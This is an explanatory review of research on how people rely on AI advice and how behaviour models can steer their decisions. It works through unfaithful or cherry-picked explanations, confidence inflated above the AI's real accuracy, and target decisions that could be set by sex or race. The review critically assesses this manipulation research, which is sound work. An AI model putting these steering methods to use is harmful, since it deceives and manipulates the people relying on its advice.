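# Using models of human reliance on AI advice to steer human decisions

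## How people rely on AI advice and how it can be steered

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer model recommends an answer, often with a confidence level or an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Researchers study this arrangement in medicine, criminal justice, finance and other fields. People respond to AI advice in fairly regular ways, so a researcher can fit a statistical model to records of their responses and use it to steer them, by choosing what to show them to make a particular decision more likely. The same procedure can steer people towards accurate answers or biased ones.

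Studies in this area repeatedly use one small task, in which participants judge whether a stranger earns more than $50,000 a year. Before deciding, they see seven facts about the person (gender, age, education, marital status, occupation, type of work and weekly hours), along with an AI's answer and a score for how much each fact counted for or against that answer. In the version used in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024), the AI was right 76% of the time, so its advice was useful, but nothing on the screen showed which recommendations were wrong.

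### Measuring reliance

Reliance is behaviour, measured by whether a person's final decision follows the AI's recommendation, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. People also rely on a machine to save time or effort, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Some researchers, including Li, Lu and Yin (2023) in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, treat trust as a hidden state behind the decisions, but they still observe the decisions rather than the trust itself.

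Reliance goes wrong in two directions, and each has its own fraction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, use the usual definitions:

- **Overreliance** = wrong recommendations that the person's decision matches ÷ all wrong recommendations
- **Underreliance** = correct recommendations that the person's decision differs from ÷ all correct recommendations

Suppose a participant works through 15 yes-or-no tasks and the AI is right on 11 of them. The participant follows it on 10 of those 11 and on 3 of the 4 it gets wrong. Underreliance is 1/11, or 9%, and overreliance is 3/4, or 75%. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation means giving the right answer, so the participant makes 10 + 1 = 11 correct decisions, or 73%, the same as the AI alone.

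If *p* is the AI's accuracy, the general relation for yes-or-no tasks is:

accuracy = *p* × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − overreliance)

To be more accurate than the AI, a person has to correct more errors than they introduce by rejecting good advice, which is hard when the AI is mostly right. A warning that made the participant catch all four errors would cut overreliance from 75% to zero. But if it also made them reject four of the eleven correct recommendations, their accuracy would still be 73%. Experiments that report only how often people follow wrong advice, or only how often they reject correct advice, therefore deserve some suspicion.

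A second problem is that both fractions count matches, and a match doesn't necessarily mean the AI influenced the person. Someone who would have guessed "over $50,000" for a surgeon anyway has not relied on the AI in any interesting sense when it gives the same answer. Most researchers deal with this by asking twice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered alone, saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, and check whether people switched when the AI was right and kept their own answer when it was wrong. A simpler measure, the switch fraction, is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's number as a share of the distance between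 that number and their first guess. Someone who guesses 40, sees 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5.

Li and Yin's participants saw the AI's advice straight away, so a decision that matched the advice doesn't prove that the advice influenced it. But different groups saw the same recommendations with different explanations, so a difference between the groups' decisions can be attributed to the explanations.

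### Explanations that persuade

The scores beside the income profile are a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input by how much it influenced the AI's recommendation. Two methods of computing these scores are the most common.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains an AI's output for a single case without access to the AI's inner workings. It makes thousands of copies of the case with some of the details changed or removed, and records the AI's output for each copy. Then it fits a simple weighted sum that reproduces those outputs as well as possible, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in the sum become the scores. In the paper's example, an AI predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The sum holds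 only for cases close to the original, and if the AI behaves erratically even there, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. The copies are also a random sample. Ribeiro and his co-authors thought the method fairly robust to this randomness, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP starts from the AI's average output, reveals the facts of a case one at a time, and credits each fact with the resulting change in the output. Because the credit depends on the order in which the facts are revealed, SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

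Suppose, for example, that the AI's average estimate of the chance that a stranger has a high income is 25%. Knowing only the stranger's age raises it to 35%, knowing only the occupation raises it to 45%, and knowing both raises it to 75%. If age comes first, age adds 10 points and occupation adds 40. If occupation comes first, occupation adds 20 and age adds 30. The averages are 20 for age and 30 for occupation, and 25 + 20 + 30 gives the final 75. SHAP's main advantage is that its scores add up exactly to the output, which LIME's do not always do. In practice, though, programs estimate the intermediate figures, often by assuming that the facts are independent of one another, even though some, such as age and marital status, plainly are not.

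Both methods aim to give a faithful explanation, one that correctly reports what drove the recommendation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines persuasiveness separately, as the ability to convince people of a prediction regardless of whether the AI is right or the explanation is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) imagines a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the AI's real reasoning. The paper argues that if the explanation is unfaithful, this may be the worst case of all.

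They also give a thought experiment that comes very close to steering. A program highlights parts of a text to explain an AI's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept good answers, reject bad ones and perform better. Yet the highlights contain no true information about how the AI reached its answer, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

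Jacovi and Goldberg think users could not tell when an explanation is unfaithful, since anyone who understood the AI well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Even specialists have difficulty measuring faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they have to use proxies, whose results vary between tasks and models.

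The experimental evidence fits this but has gaps. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's classifications of line charts from highlighted stretches of the line. The researchers had built the AI's rule themselves, so they could set how much of the highlight overlapped with the part the rule used: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether mild distortion does harm. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study with chess puzzles, people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. But they were not significantly more satisfied with empty explanations than with none, so satisfaction may be a poor measure.

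### The steering loop

The experiments that use a behaviour model to steer people share a sequence of five steps.

1. Record decisions. Participants work through tasks with AI advice, and the researchers store each task, the advice shown and the final decision.
2. Fit a behaviour model to those records, so that it predicts the decision from the task and the advice.
3. Set a target decision for each new task.
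4. Choose what to show. A program searches the possible displays for the one that, according to the behaviour model, gives the target decision the highest probability.
5. Test the result on new people, and compare them with others who see ordinary advice.

If *x* is the task, *r* the AI's recommendation and *t* the target, step 4 is to find the display *e* that maximises P(decision = *t* | *x*, *r*, *e*). This doesn't require the display to be faithful, so a designer who wants a faithful display, or at least one that doesn't contradict the recommendation, has to add that as a separate constraint.

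Helpful and harmful steering differ only in step 3. Setting the target is hard for a well-meaning designer, because a system that already knew the right answers would not need the person. Li and Yin, like the *From Text to Trust* experiments, set it by combining the AI's recommendation with an estimate of what the person would have decided alone. This combination tends to be more accurate than either one. The target can still be wrong, in which case successful steering leads people into the error. Someone who wants biased decisions doesn't need this estimate and can set the target by sex or race.

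Step 5 is important because the search in step 4 favours displays for which the behaviour model makes extreme predictions. Some of those displays will be unlike anything in the records, which makes the predictions unreliable, so the predicted effects need to be tested on new people. Li and Yin altered explanations without using the AI model itself, so a third party could do the same with only control of the screen and a record of past decisions.

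Designers can alter several parts of the advice, the simplest being the displayed confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. If a designer displays 85% in place of each 70%, people may follow more of the recommendations, but the display now overstates the AI's accuracy. Even calibrated confidence may not help people decide which recommendations to reject. An AI that is right on 76% of tasks and displays "76%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it shows the same confidence whether its answer is right or wrong.

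Explanation scores give a designer more options, since a program can raise or lower each one separately. A designer can also leave every argument as it is and select which ones the person reads. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote one argument for each fact in the profile, and *From Text to Trust* states that these arguments need not reflect the AI's true rationale. Finally, people who do a series of tasks with feedback see the AI succeed and fail, and whoever controls the recommendations can choose when the failures happen.

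### The standard experiment and its limits

Nearly all the evidence comes from studies in which researchers recruit people through a paid online platform, assign them at random to different displays, and give them a series of short tasks with known answers. The income experiment in *From Text to Trust* is typical. Participants on Prolific read a tutorial, did five practice tasks without AI and saw the correct answer after each, then did the 15 main tasks. They earned $1.20, and those who got more than 85% right entered a raffle for another $1. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks. The median participant took about eight minutes.

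The strength of the design is random assignment. If two groups differ only in the display they see, and their decisions differ by more than chance would produce, the display caused the difference. This is good evidence about whether steering works at all on these people and these tasks.

Overreliance, or accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, is weak evidence that a person decided badly. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person with the same information could have made a better one. Taking an umbrella on a forecast of rain is sensible even if the day stays dry. The paper found that, of 39 studies reporting shortcomings in people's decisions with AI predictions, only 10 had given participants enough information to support the claim.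 For example, a participant who is asked to predict incomes, and who knows nothing about them except that the AI is right three times in four, does best by accepting all its advice. This participant reasons correctly but accepts every wrong answer, so their measured overreliance is 100%.

Participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, with an average of about 309 people per study, and seven studies used a simulated AI. A judge with a defendant in the room has knowledge, time and responsibilities that an online worker does not, and could be harder to steer, or easier after a long day of similar cases. We can't tell which from these experiments. Findings from yes-or-no tasks also don't transfer easily to chatbots, which may argue for both options or shape the question itself over a long conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that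 agreement and switching are poor measures of reliance on chatbots.

Some participants may not be people. In April 2026, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform that many earlier experiments used. Prolific funded the study and built its detector, and a critic objected that outsiders could not check the tool. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed the tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless scripts mostly add noise to an ordinary experiment, but non-human responses are a more serious problem for steering, because a behaviour model fitted to data that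 includes them would partly describe how software responds to AI advice.

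## Models that predict what people do with AI advice

Some researchers build behaviour models from a theory of how people weigh information, while others fit a general-purpose program to past decisions without a theory. Both kinds of model can predict decisions fairly well. Steering also requires accurate predictions of how people will respond to displays they have not yet seen, which are harder to test.

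### Advice as a change in the weights

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, treat AI advice as something that changes how much each fact counts in a person's judgement. They start with what people decide on their own. Each fact about a case becomes a number *x* between 0 and 1, the person gives it a weight *w*, and the weighted sum becomes a probability:

P(yes) = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

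A sum of zero gives 50%, and the model predicts "yes" for anything higher. Since weights differ between people, the researchers estimate a spread of plausible weights and average over it.

Participants judged whether a patient had diabetes. For example, a participant might consider only two facts: the patient's blood glucose, which is 0.5 on the scale and has a weight of 2, and her sex, which counts as 1 for a woman and has a weight of −0.3. The sum is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so P(diabetes) is 67%.

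If the AI's recommendation appears immediately, along with its confidence *c*, each weight shifts:

new weight = *w* + *c*δ if the AI recommends "yes", or *w* − *c*δ if it recommends "no"

Here δ measures how strongly the advice influences the participant. It can differ between facts but must have the same sign for all of them, positive for someone who leans towards the AI and negative for someone who leans away. Suppose δ is 0.6 for both facts and the AI answers "no diabetes" with 90% confidence. Both weights fall by 0.54, the sum becomes −0.11, and P(diabetes) drops to 47%, so the predicted decision flips. At 60% confidence the sum would be 0.16 and the participant would still answer "diabetes". Oddly, the equation implies that advice has little effect on decisions about patients whose numbers are all close to zero, however much the participant trusts the AI.

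When people answer before seeing the recommendation, the model discards any weights that would have produced a different first answer. It then uses one δ for advice that agrees with the person and another for advice that contradicts them, and it leaves out confidence because the screen doesn't show it. If our participant has answered "diabetes" and the AI disagrees, a δ of 0.4 leaves P(diabetes) at 52%, so they keep their answer, while a δ of 0.6 lowers it to 45%, so they switch.

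In the third arrangement people see only an explanation, which highlights the most influential facts without revealing the AI's answer. The model splits attention between the highlighted facts and the rest:

P(yes) = δ × P(yes, from highlighted facts) + (1 − δ) × P(yes, from the other facts)

Our participant would give 73% from glucose alone and 43% from sex alone. If 80% of their attention goes to the highlighted fact, they would give 67% when glucose is highlighted and 49% when sex is. According to the model, moving the highlight is enough to change the decision.

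Li and colleagues tested the framework on 202 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each judged 30 patients using six facts about each patient. Fifty-three of the participants worked without AI, and the researchers used their answers to estimate the unaided weights, which predicted unaided decisions with 67.3% accuracy. The other participants saw one of the three kinds of advice from an AI that was right 87% of the time. The researchers fitted the model to half of each of these participants' decisions and tested it on the other half. The table shows how often each model predicted the final decision correctly.

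| Model | Immediate recommendation | Recommendation after first answer | Explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' framework | 80.0% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| Logistic regression (one weighted sum) | 75.3% | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 76.8% | 81.2% | 71.1% |
| Support vector machine (a boundary between the answers) | 75.4% | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| Neural network | 75.3% | 77.7% | 68.6% |
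| Cost-benefit model | 73.9% | – | – |

They also scored the probabilities with negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to what the person actually did. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns 50% scores 0.69. For immediate recommendations, the framework scored 0.435 and the best alternative 0.522, roughly equivalent to assigning the actual decision a probability of 65% versus 59%. With explanations alone, logistic regression was slightly better than the framework on both measures, which is a weakness for anyone who wants to steer people by altering explanations.

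The fitted values of δ also suggest that immediate recommendations influenced people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking more than they influenced intuitive thinkers. The paper's introduction also reports that explanations redirected intuitive people's attention more than reflective people's, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The framework treats every task separately. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had proposed a hidden Markov model that instead tracks how a person's trust changes from one task to the next.

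### Neural networks and cost-benefit models

A neural network doesn't need a theory of how advice works. Its inputs are the facts, the recommendation and the explanation, and it passes them through a layer of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

P(yes) = σ(*b* + *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + …), where each *h* = max(0, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant)

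Suppose one unit adds 1 if the AI recommends "diabetes", adds 1 if the screen highlights glucose, and subtracts 1. It outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. With *b* = −0.5 and *v* = 2, P(diabetes) is 82% in the first case and 38% in the second. A network can learn such a combination from the records even if no researcher thought of it. Li and Yin, for example, use a two-layer network to search for persuasive explanations.

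However, neural networks need a lot of data, and researchers can rarely learn from their weights why people behave as they do. In the diabetes experiment, the network had the lowest accuracy in two of the three conditions, but it was at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues' framework could draw on about 1,600 unaided decisions by other people, while the standard models, including the network, had to learn each participant's habits from 15 decisions. The result is good evidence that a theory helps when there are few records of each person, but it doesn't show which approach would be more accurate with thousands of records.

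Cost-benefit models start from what a person stands to gain. In Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. If the AI is right with probability *c*, then:

value of accepting = *c* − β(1 − *c*)

value of rejecting = (1 − *c*) − β*c*

P(accept) = σ(*s* × [value of accepting − value of rejecting])

The number *s* is the person's sensitivity to the difference in value between accepting and rejecting. With *c* = 70%, β = 0.5 and *s* = 2, accepting is worth 0.55 and rejecting is worth −0.05, so P(accept) is 77%.

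When there are only two possible answers, accepting the AI's advice is the better bet whenever its confidence is above 50%, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. People don't behave this way. Wang and colleagues asked 404 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether borrowers would default on 40 loans each, and the screen showed the AI's calibrated confidence. Among the models that ignored the person's own opinion, the best was one in which people take the better option at a fixed rate. Accepting was always the better option here, so this model predicted the same acceptance rate for every loan. Models in which acceptance rises with the AI's confidence did worse.

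Adding the person's own judgement to the model improved its predictions. If someone thinks the AI's answer has only a 40% chance of being right, averaging this with the AI's 70% gives 55%, and P(accept) falls from 77% to 57%. The best version moves both probabilities towards 50%, combines them by multiplying their odds, and then adjusts P(accept) again according to whether the person agrees with the AI. It only matched logistic regression, although its performance varied less.

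The model was more useful for showing the effect of stakes. In the example above, raising β from 0.5 to 2 would raise acceptance from 77% to 92%, because choosing the better option matters more. In the experiment, though, people facing the larger penalty were more doubtful of the AI. According to the fitted curves, they treated a 70% chance that it was right as about 63%, while people facing the smaller penalty treated it as about 84%.

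*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort involved. If an explanation takes as long to check as the task itself, it doesn't change this comparison, which may be why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. An explanation that makes the AI's answer to a hard task quick to check should make people more willing to check it.

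### CoAX and the strategies behind the answers

The models described so far relate inputs to decisions. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to reproduce the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Their participants guessed what the AI would answer instead of making their own decisions, so CoAX models how people read explanations and doesn't directly predict reliance. The researchers worked in five steps.

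1. They asked 20 students to think aloud while guessing an AI's answers, and sorted what the students said into strategies.
2. They wrote each strategy as a small program.
3. They collected guesses from 335 people on Prolific about wine quality, forest type or income. Some saw no explanation, some saw how important each fact was, and some saw a full feature attribution, which also shows the direction in which each fact pushed.
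4. They fitted the strategies to each person's guesses and kept the one that fitted best.
5. They ran virtual experiments with simulated participants.

The strategy that people used with full feature attributions was to add up the bars:

P(type 1) = σ(ζ × sum of the signed scores)

If three facts score +0.6, −0.2 and +0.1, their scores sum to 0.5. With ζ at 2.8, about the average fitted value, the model predicts an 80% probability that the person will guess "type 1".

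People often relied on memory when they had no directions to add up. In CoAX, each remembered case counts toward its own label with a weight of e^(−α*d*) / √*t*, where *d* is its distance from the current case and *t* is the time since the person saw it. A case from four steps ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from the last step. Some people compared cases on the same few facts every time, while others used whichever facts the explanation marked as important. A few matched cases by their pattern of importance scores and ignored the facts themselves, which is a mistake because a fact's importance depends on its value. When people saw importance scores, a strategy that ignored the explanation was the best fit for 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset.

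Rawshan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between the average scores of people and of simulated participants, but a high correlation doesn't mean the scores were equal. In the income task, the simulated scores were 3 to 8 percentage points too low in all five conditions. For example, people with feature attributions guessed the AI's answer correctly 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the simulated participants.

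The fit to individuals is harder to interpret. With feature attributions, CoAX had a negative log-likelihood of 0.31, against 0.43 for a neural network (lower is better). But CoAX also has more adjustable parameters, and it does worse than the network on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter (25.7 against 21.3, where lower is again better). The researchers also scored CoAX on the same 18 answers per session that they fitted it to, so these figures measure how well it reproduces known answers. The competing models were also at a disadvantage, because they were trained on the AI's answers and used the human ones only for tuning. CoAX's main contribution is therefore its catalogue of strategies, which would be hard to extract from the weights of a neural network.

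### How beliefs move after a recommendation

A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how far the advice moved someone. To measure this, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people on Prolific to judge 160 photographs of faces each. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unexplained workings of the AI.) For each photograph, people estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

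People left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of the 60,252 cases, and the average movement towards the AI's recommendation was only 7 percentage points. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, less than a third of the gain they would have made by always copying the AI, which was right 76.3% of the time. Estimates moved so little partly because much of the advice confirmed what people already believed. When someone was at least 90% sure that a face was over 21 and the AI agreed, the average change was under one point. When someone gave at most a 10% chance that the face was over 21 and the AI said it was, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Milder disagreements moved estimates by about 8 points.

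Kovach and colleagues compared several rules for this movement. For someone who starts at 2.5% and then sees "More likely Over 21", the fitted rules give the following predictions:

- A distorted version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives new odds = 1.15 × 2.75^0.51 × (old odds)^0.78. The 2.75 is how many times more often the AI answers "over" for people who are over 21 than for people who are not. The prediction is 10%.
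- The contraction rule pulls everyone towards a fixed belief, so new belief = 0.70 × old belief + 0.30 × 85%. The prediction is 27%.
- Weighted inertial updating pulls people only as far as they need to go to agree with the AI. Below 50%, new belief = 0.44 × old belief + 0.56 × 50%, and from 50% upwards nothing changes. The prediction is 29%.

The last two come much closer to the observed 31.8%. The Bayesian rule fails because it barely changes a belief near zero, whereas people who had seemed nearly certain often changed their minds. The contraction rule wrongly lowers a belief of 95% to 92% after the AI has agreed with it.

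Weighted inertial updating needs only one fitted number, but its use for steering is limited because it predicts that a recommendation will never reverse a yes-or-no decision. It mixes the old belief with 50%, so it can never move anyone's belief past 50%. Some reversals must have happened, or accuracy would not have risen. A more flexible version allows reversals by replacing the 50% with a personal threshold, which averages 68% after an "over" recommendation. The activation-integration model, which researchers have used to choose how confident an AI should appear, accounts for inertia by modeling whether a person responds to advice separately from how far they then move.

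### Judging a stated accuracy

Suppose a behaviour model predicts 75% of people's decisions correctly. If those people followed the AI on 75% of tasks, a rule that always predicts "follows the AI" would do just as well without looking at the task. The right comparison is therefore with the best simple rule for the situation:

- If the recommendation appears immediately, always predict that the person follows it.
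- If the person has already answered, always predict that they keep their answer.
- If there is no recommendation, predict what they would have decided unaided.

In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li and colleagues compared their framework with five trained models but not with the rule "follows the AI", which makes their results less certain. Their 80.0% accuracy for immediate recommendations would be 20 points better than that rule if participants followed the AI 60% of the time, but no better if they followed it 80% of the time. The 82.5% for delayed recommendations is also hard to interpret, because the model already has the person's first answer and people tend to stick to their first answers.

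A model can also have high accuracy and still miss most rejections. For example, suppose people follow the AI in 75 of 100 decisions and reject it in 25. If a model predicts 10 rejections and gets 8 right, its accuracy is 81%, better than the 75% from always predicting "follows", but it misses 17 of the 25 rejections. A designer who wants to know when people will reject advice, good or bad, needs to know how many rejections the model misses.

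Kovach and colleagues use a measure called completeness, which includes the comparison with a simple rule:

completeness = (error of the simple rule − error of the model) ÷ (error of the simple rule − error of the best possible rule)

The simple rule predicts that nobody changes their mind. Even the best possible rule makes errors, because people with the same starting belief and advice don't all react the same way. Weighted inertial updating scored 91% on this scale and the Bayesian rule scored 42%. The difference is much less clear in their raw squared errors, which were 0.034 and 0.040.

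Those figures describe people in aggregate. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the ranking of the three rules changed. The Bayesian rule fit the average worst, but it was the best fit for 38% of participants, the largest group. Another 8.5% never changed an answer.

A model of the average person can predict a crowd's behaviour accurately but be wrong about most of its members. If half the participants accept advice 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average is 60%. Predicting "accepts" for everyone is right 60% of the time, while a model that knows which group each person belongs to is right 80% of the time. In *Mix and Match*, Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work for this, including Wang and colleagues' cost-benefit model. They replace the average person with several types of decision-maker, each with its own unaided judgement,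 perceived penalty and sensitivity, and estimate from the data how far each type accounts for a decision. They report that their model predicted decisions better than the alternatives they tested. In their model, the same person can resemble different types on different tasks, which seems realistic but makes it harder to label someone as easy or hard to steer.

A designer who shows everyone the same display only needs to predict how people behave on average. Personalised steering requires records of the individual, or at least enough of their decisions to guess which type of user they are.

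### Predicting the effect of a changed display

A model can also predict behaviour well but contain nothing a designer could change. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes joint accuracy with four numbers: the person's accuracy *h*, the AI's accuracy *a*, and the rates at which people follow correct advice (*C*) and incorrect advice (*W*).

accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *W*) + (1 − *h*)*aC*

If *h* is 65%, *a* is 76%, *C* is 50% and *W* is 30%, the prediction is 49.4 + 10.9 + 13.3 = 73.6%. The equation is useful for finding out whether people take too little advice or can't tell good advice from bad. For example, if *C* and *W* are equal, people do best by accepting all the advice, which only matches the AI's accuracy. But the equation has no term for the display, so it can't be used to predict how a new explanation would change *C* or *W*.

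Models that include the display can still be wrong about its effect. In the diabetes experiment, the highlights came from SHAP, so they depended on the patient. If glucose tends to be highlighted when it is unusually high, a model may attribute the effect of the high reading to the highlight. It would still predict ordinary cases well, because the highlight and the high reading occur together. The error would appear only when someone highlighted glucose for a patient with a normal reading, which is the sort of change a steering program makes. Showing randomly chosen highlights during data collection would separate the two effects.

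The experiment with faces shows how a correlation can mislead designers. People who thought the AI more accurate gave its recommendations more weight, so a designer might display the AI's accuracy to increase reliance. Kovach and colleagues showed the accuracy to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Those participants estimated it at 68% on average, the others estimated it at 67%, and the two groups revised their beliefs in much the same way.

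A model's accuracy in predicting individual decisions is a poor substitute for testing the displays on new people, the last step of the steering loop. If 60% of people accept advice with one display and 70% with another, a model based only on those rates will predict that everyone accepts. It will be wrong about 40% of decisions with the first display and 30% with the second, but it will still identify the more persuasive display.

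## Overstating an AI's confidence to improve human decisions

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) was one of the first studies to run the complete steering loop, and it changed only the AI's displayed confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou fitted a behaviour model to several thousand decisions and used it to work out how far to overstate that confidence. They then tested the overstated version on new people, who generally ended up more accurate than people who saw the original confidence.

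### Whether people move, and how far

Participants answered 32 questions from one of four tasks. They chose which of two periods a painting came from (Art), which of two US cities a photograph showed (Cities), whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic (Sarcasm), or whether a person had a high income (Census). They answered by placing a marker on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. The AI's advice then appeared on the same slider, and they could move their marker. The researchers told participants the AI was about 80% accurate but never told them which answers were right.

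The "AI" was really the average first answer of an earlier group of participants, so its confidence was high on easy questions and low on hard ones. Its confidence was also roughly calibrated.

People moved their marker about half the time, from 35% of cases on Sarcasm to 56% on Cities. The activation-integration model therefore has two stages. The activation stage predicts the probability that someone moves the marker by more than its own width. The integration stage predicts how far they move it if they do. Each stage is a small neural network with the same 12 inputs, including the person's initial confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agree, and the person's age, sex, education and opinion of AI.

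The activation stage had an AUC above 0.8 on people whose data the researchers had held back. Given one case in which someone changed their answer and one in which someone didn't, the model gives the first a higher probability more than 80% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). The integration stage had an R² of 0.73, so it accounted for 73% of the variation in how people's answers shifted. But the R² covers only the people who changed their answers, and it doesn't measure how well the two stages together predict a final answer.

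### The inflated display

If *c* is the AI's confidence in the answer it recommends, the display shows:

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α*L* + β))), where *L* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

*L* is the log-odds of the AI's confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's confidence unchanged. Raising α exaggerates the difference between weak and strong confidence, and raising β increases every displayed confidence. For example, if α = 1 and β = 1, an AI with 60% confidence has *L* = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the exponent is −1.41 and the display shows 80%. A confidence of 90% becomes 96%, and a confidence of 50% becomes 73%.

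The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. It cannot distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, so it inflates the AI's stated confidence in both. If the AI is calibrated, 40 out of 100 recommendations at 60% confidence are wrong, and all 40 now appear at 80%.

A program searched for the values of α and β that would minimise people's total predicted error on a set of questions with known answers. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance that someone will raise their confidence in the right answer from 40% to 70%, and otherwise leave it unchanged. If the error is −ln(confidence in the right answer), the expected error is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.64. If a bolder display raised the chance of moving to 60% and the new confidence to 75%, the expected error would fall to 0.54. On questions where the AI is wrong, the bolder display increases the error. The search produced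 a large β, so the display shows high confidence even when the AI only slightly favours one answer.

Everyone sees the same curve, and no one has to set a target for each new question. In practice the target decision is whatever the AI recommends.

### What happened to accuracy

In simulations with the behaviour model, overstating the AI's confidence raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when the advice was 79% accurate. The gain was 0.7 points at 75% advice accuracy and 3.1 points at 85%.

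Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 people in the US for each task and randomly showed each person either the original or the inflated confidence. The inflated confidence improved accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks, and people moved their markers 3.3% more often. The paper shows the gains for each task only in a chart, and it reports statistical significance for confidence but not for accuracy. A replication with 50 people per task in the UK used the same curve and found larger effects. Final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the inflated display on Art and 1.7 points higher on Cities. The effect on accuracy was significant when the two countries were pooled (*p* = 0.009).

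The UK replication covered only the two tasks on which the AI was most accurate. The table shows how people and the AI performed in the original US data, before anyone inflated the AI's confidence.

| Task | People alone | People with ordinary advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

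On every task, people would have done better to copy the AI than to use their own judgement. Even adding the UK gain of 8.5 points to the US figure for Art would give 84%, 6 points below the AI alone.

The groups were also small, with about 25 people per display. In another experiment by the same researchers, groups of that size differed by as much as 7 points before seeing any advice, so the 8.5 points could partly reflect chance differences between the groups.

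### Better judgement or more obedience

The gain could simply come from people obeying a more accurate adviser. Suppose a bolder display makes people follow all advice, right or wrong, 10 percentage points more often. If the AI's accuracy is *p*, people's accuracy on yes-or-no questions changes by 10 × (2*p* − 1) points. They gain 8 points when the AI is right 90% of the time, 5.6 points at 78%, and nothing at 50%. This effect would therefore be largest on the tasks where the AI is most accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that pattern in both their simulations and their US experiment.

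The AI was almost as accurate on Cities as on Art, so equal increases in obedience should have improved accuracy by similar amounts. In the UK, the inflated display increased movement by 17 points on Cities and 10 points on Art, yet accuracy rose much less on Cities. Much of the extra movement may have changed people's confidence without changing their answers, or the difference may be noise.

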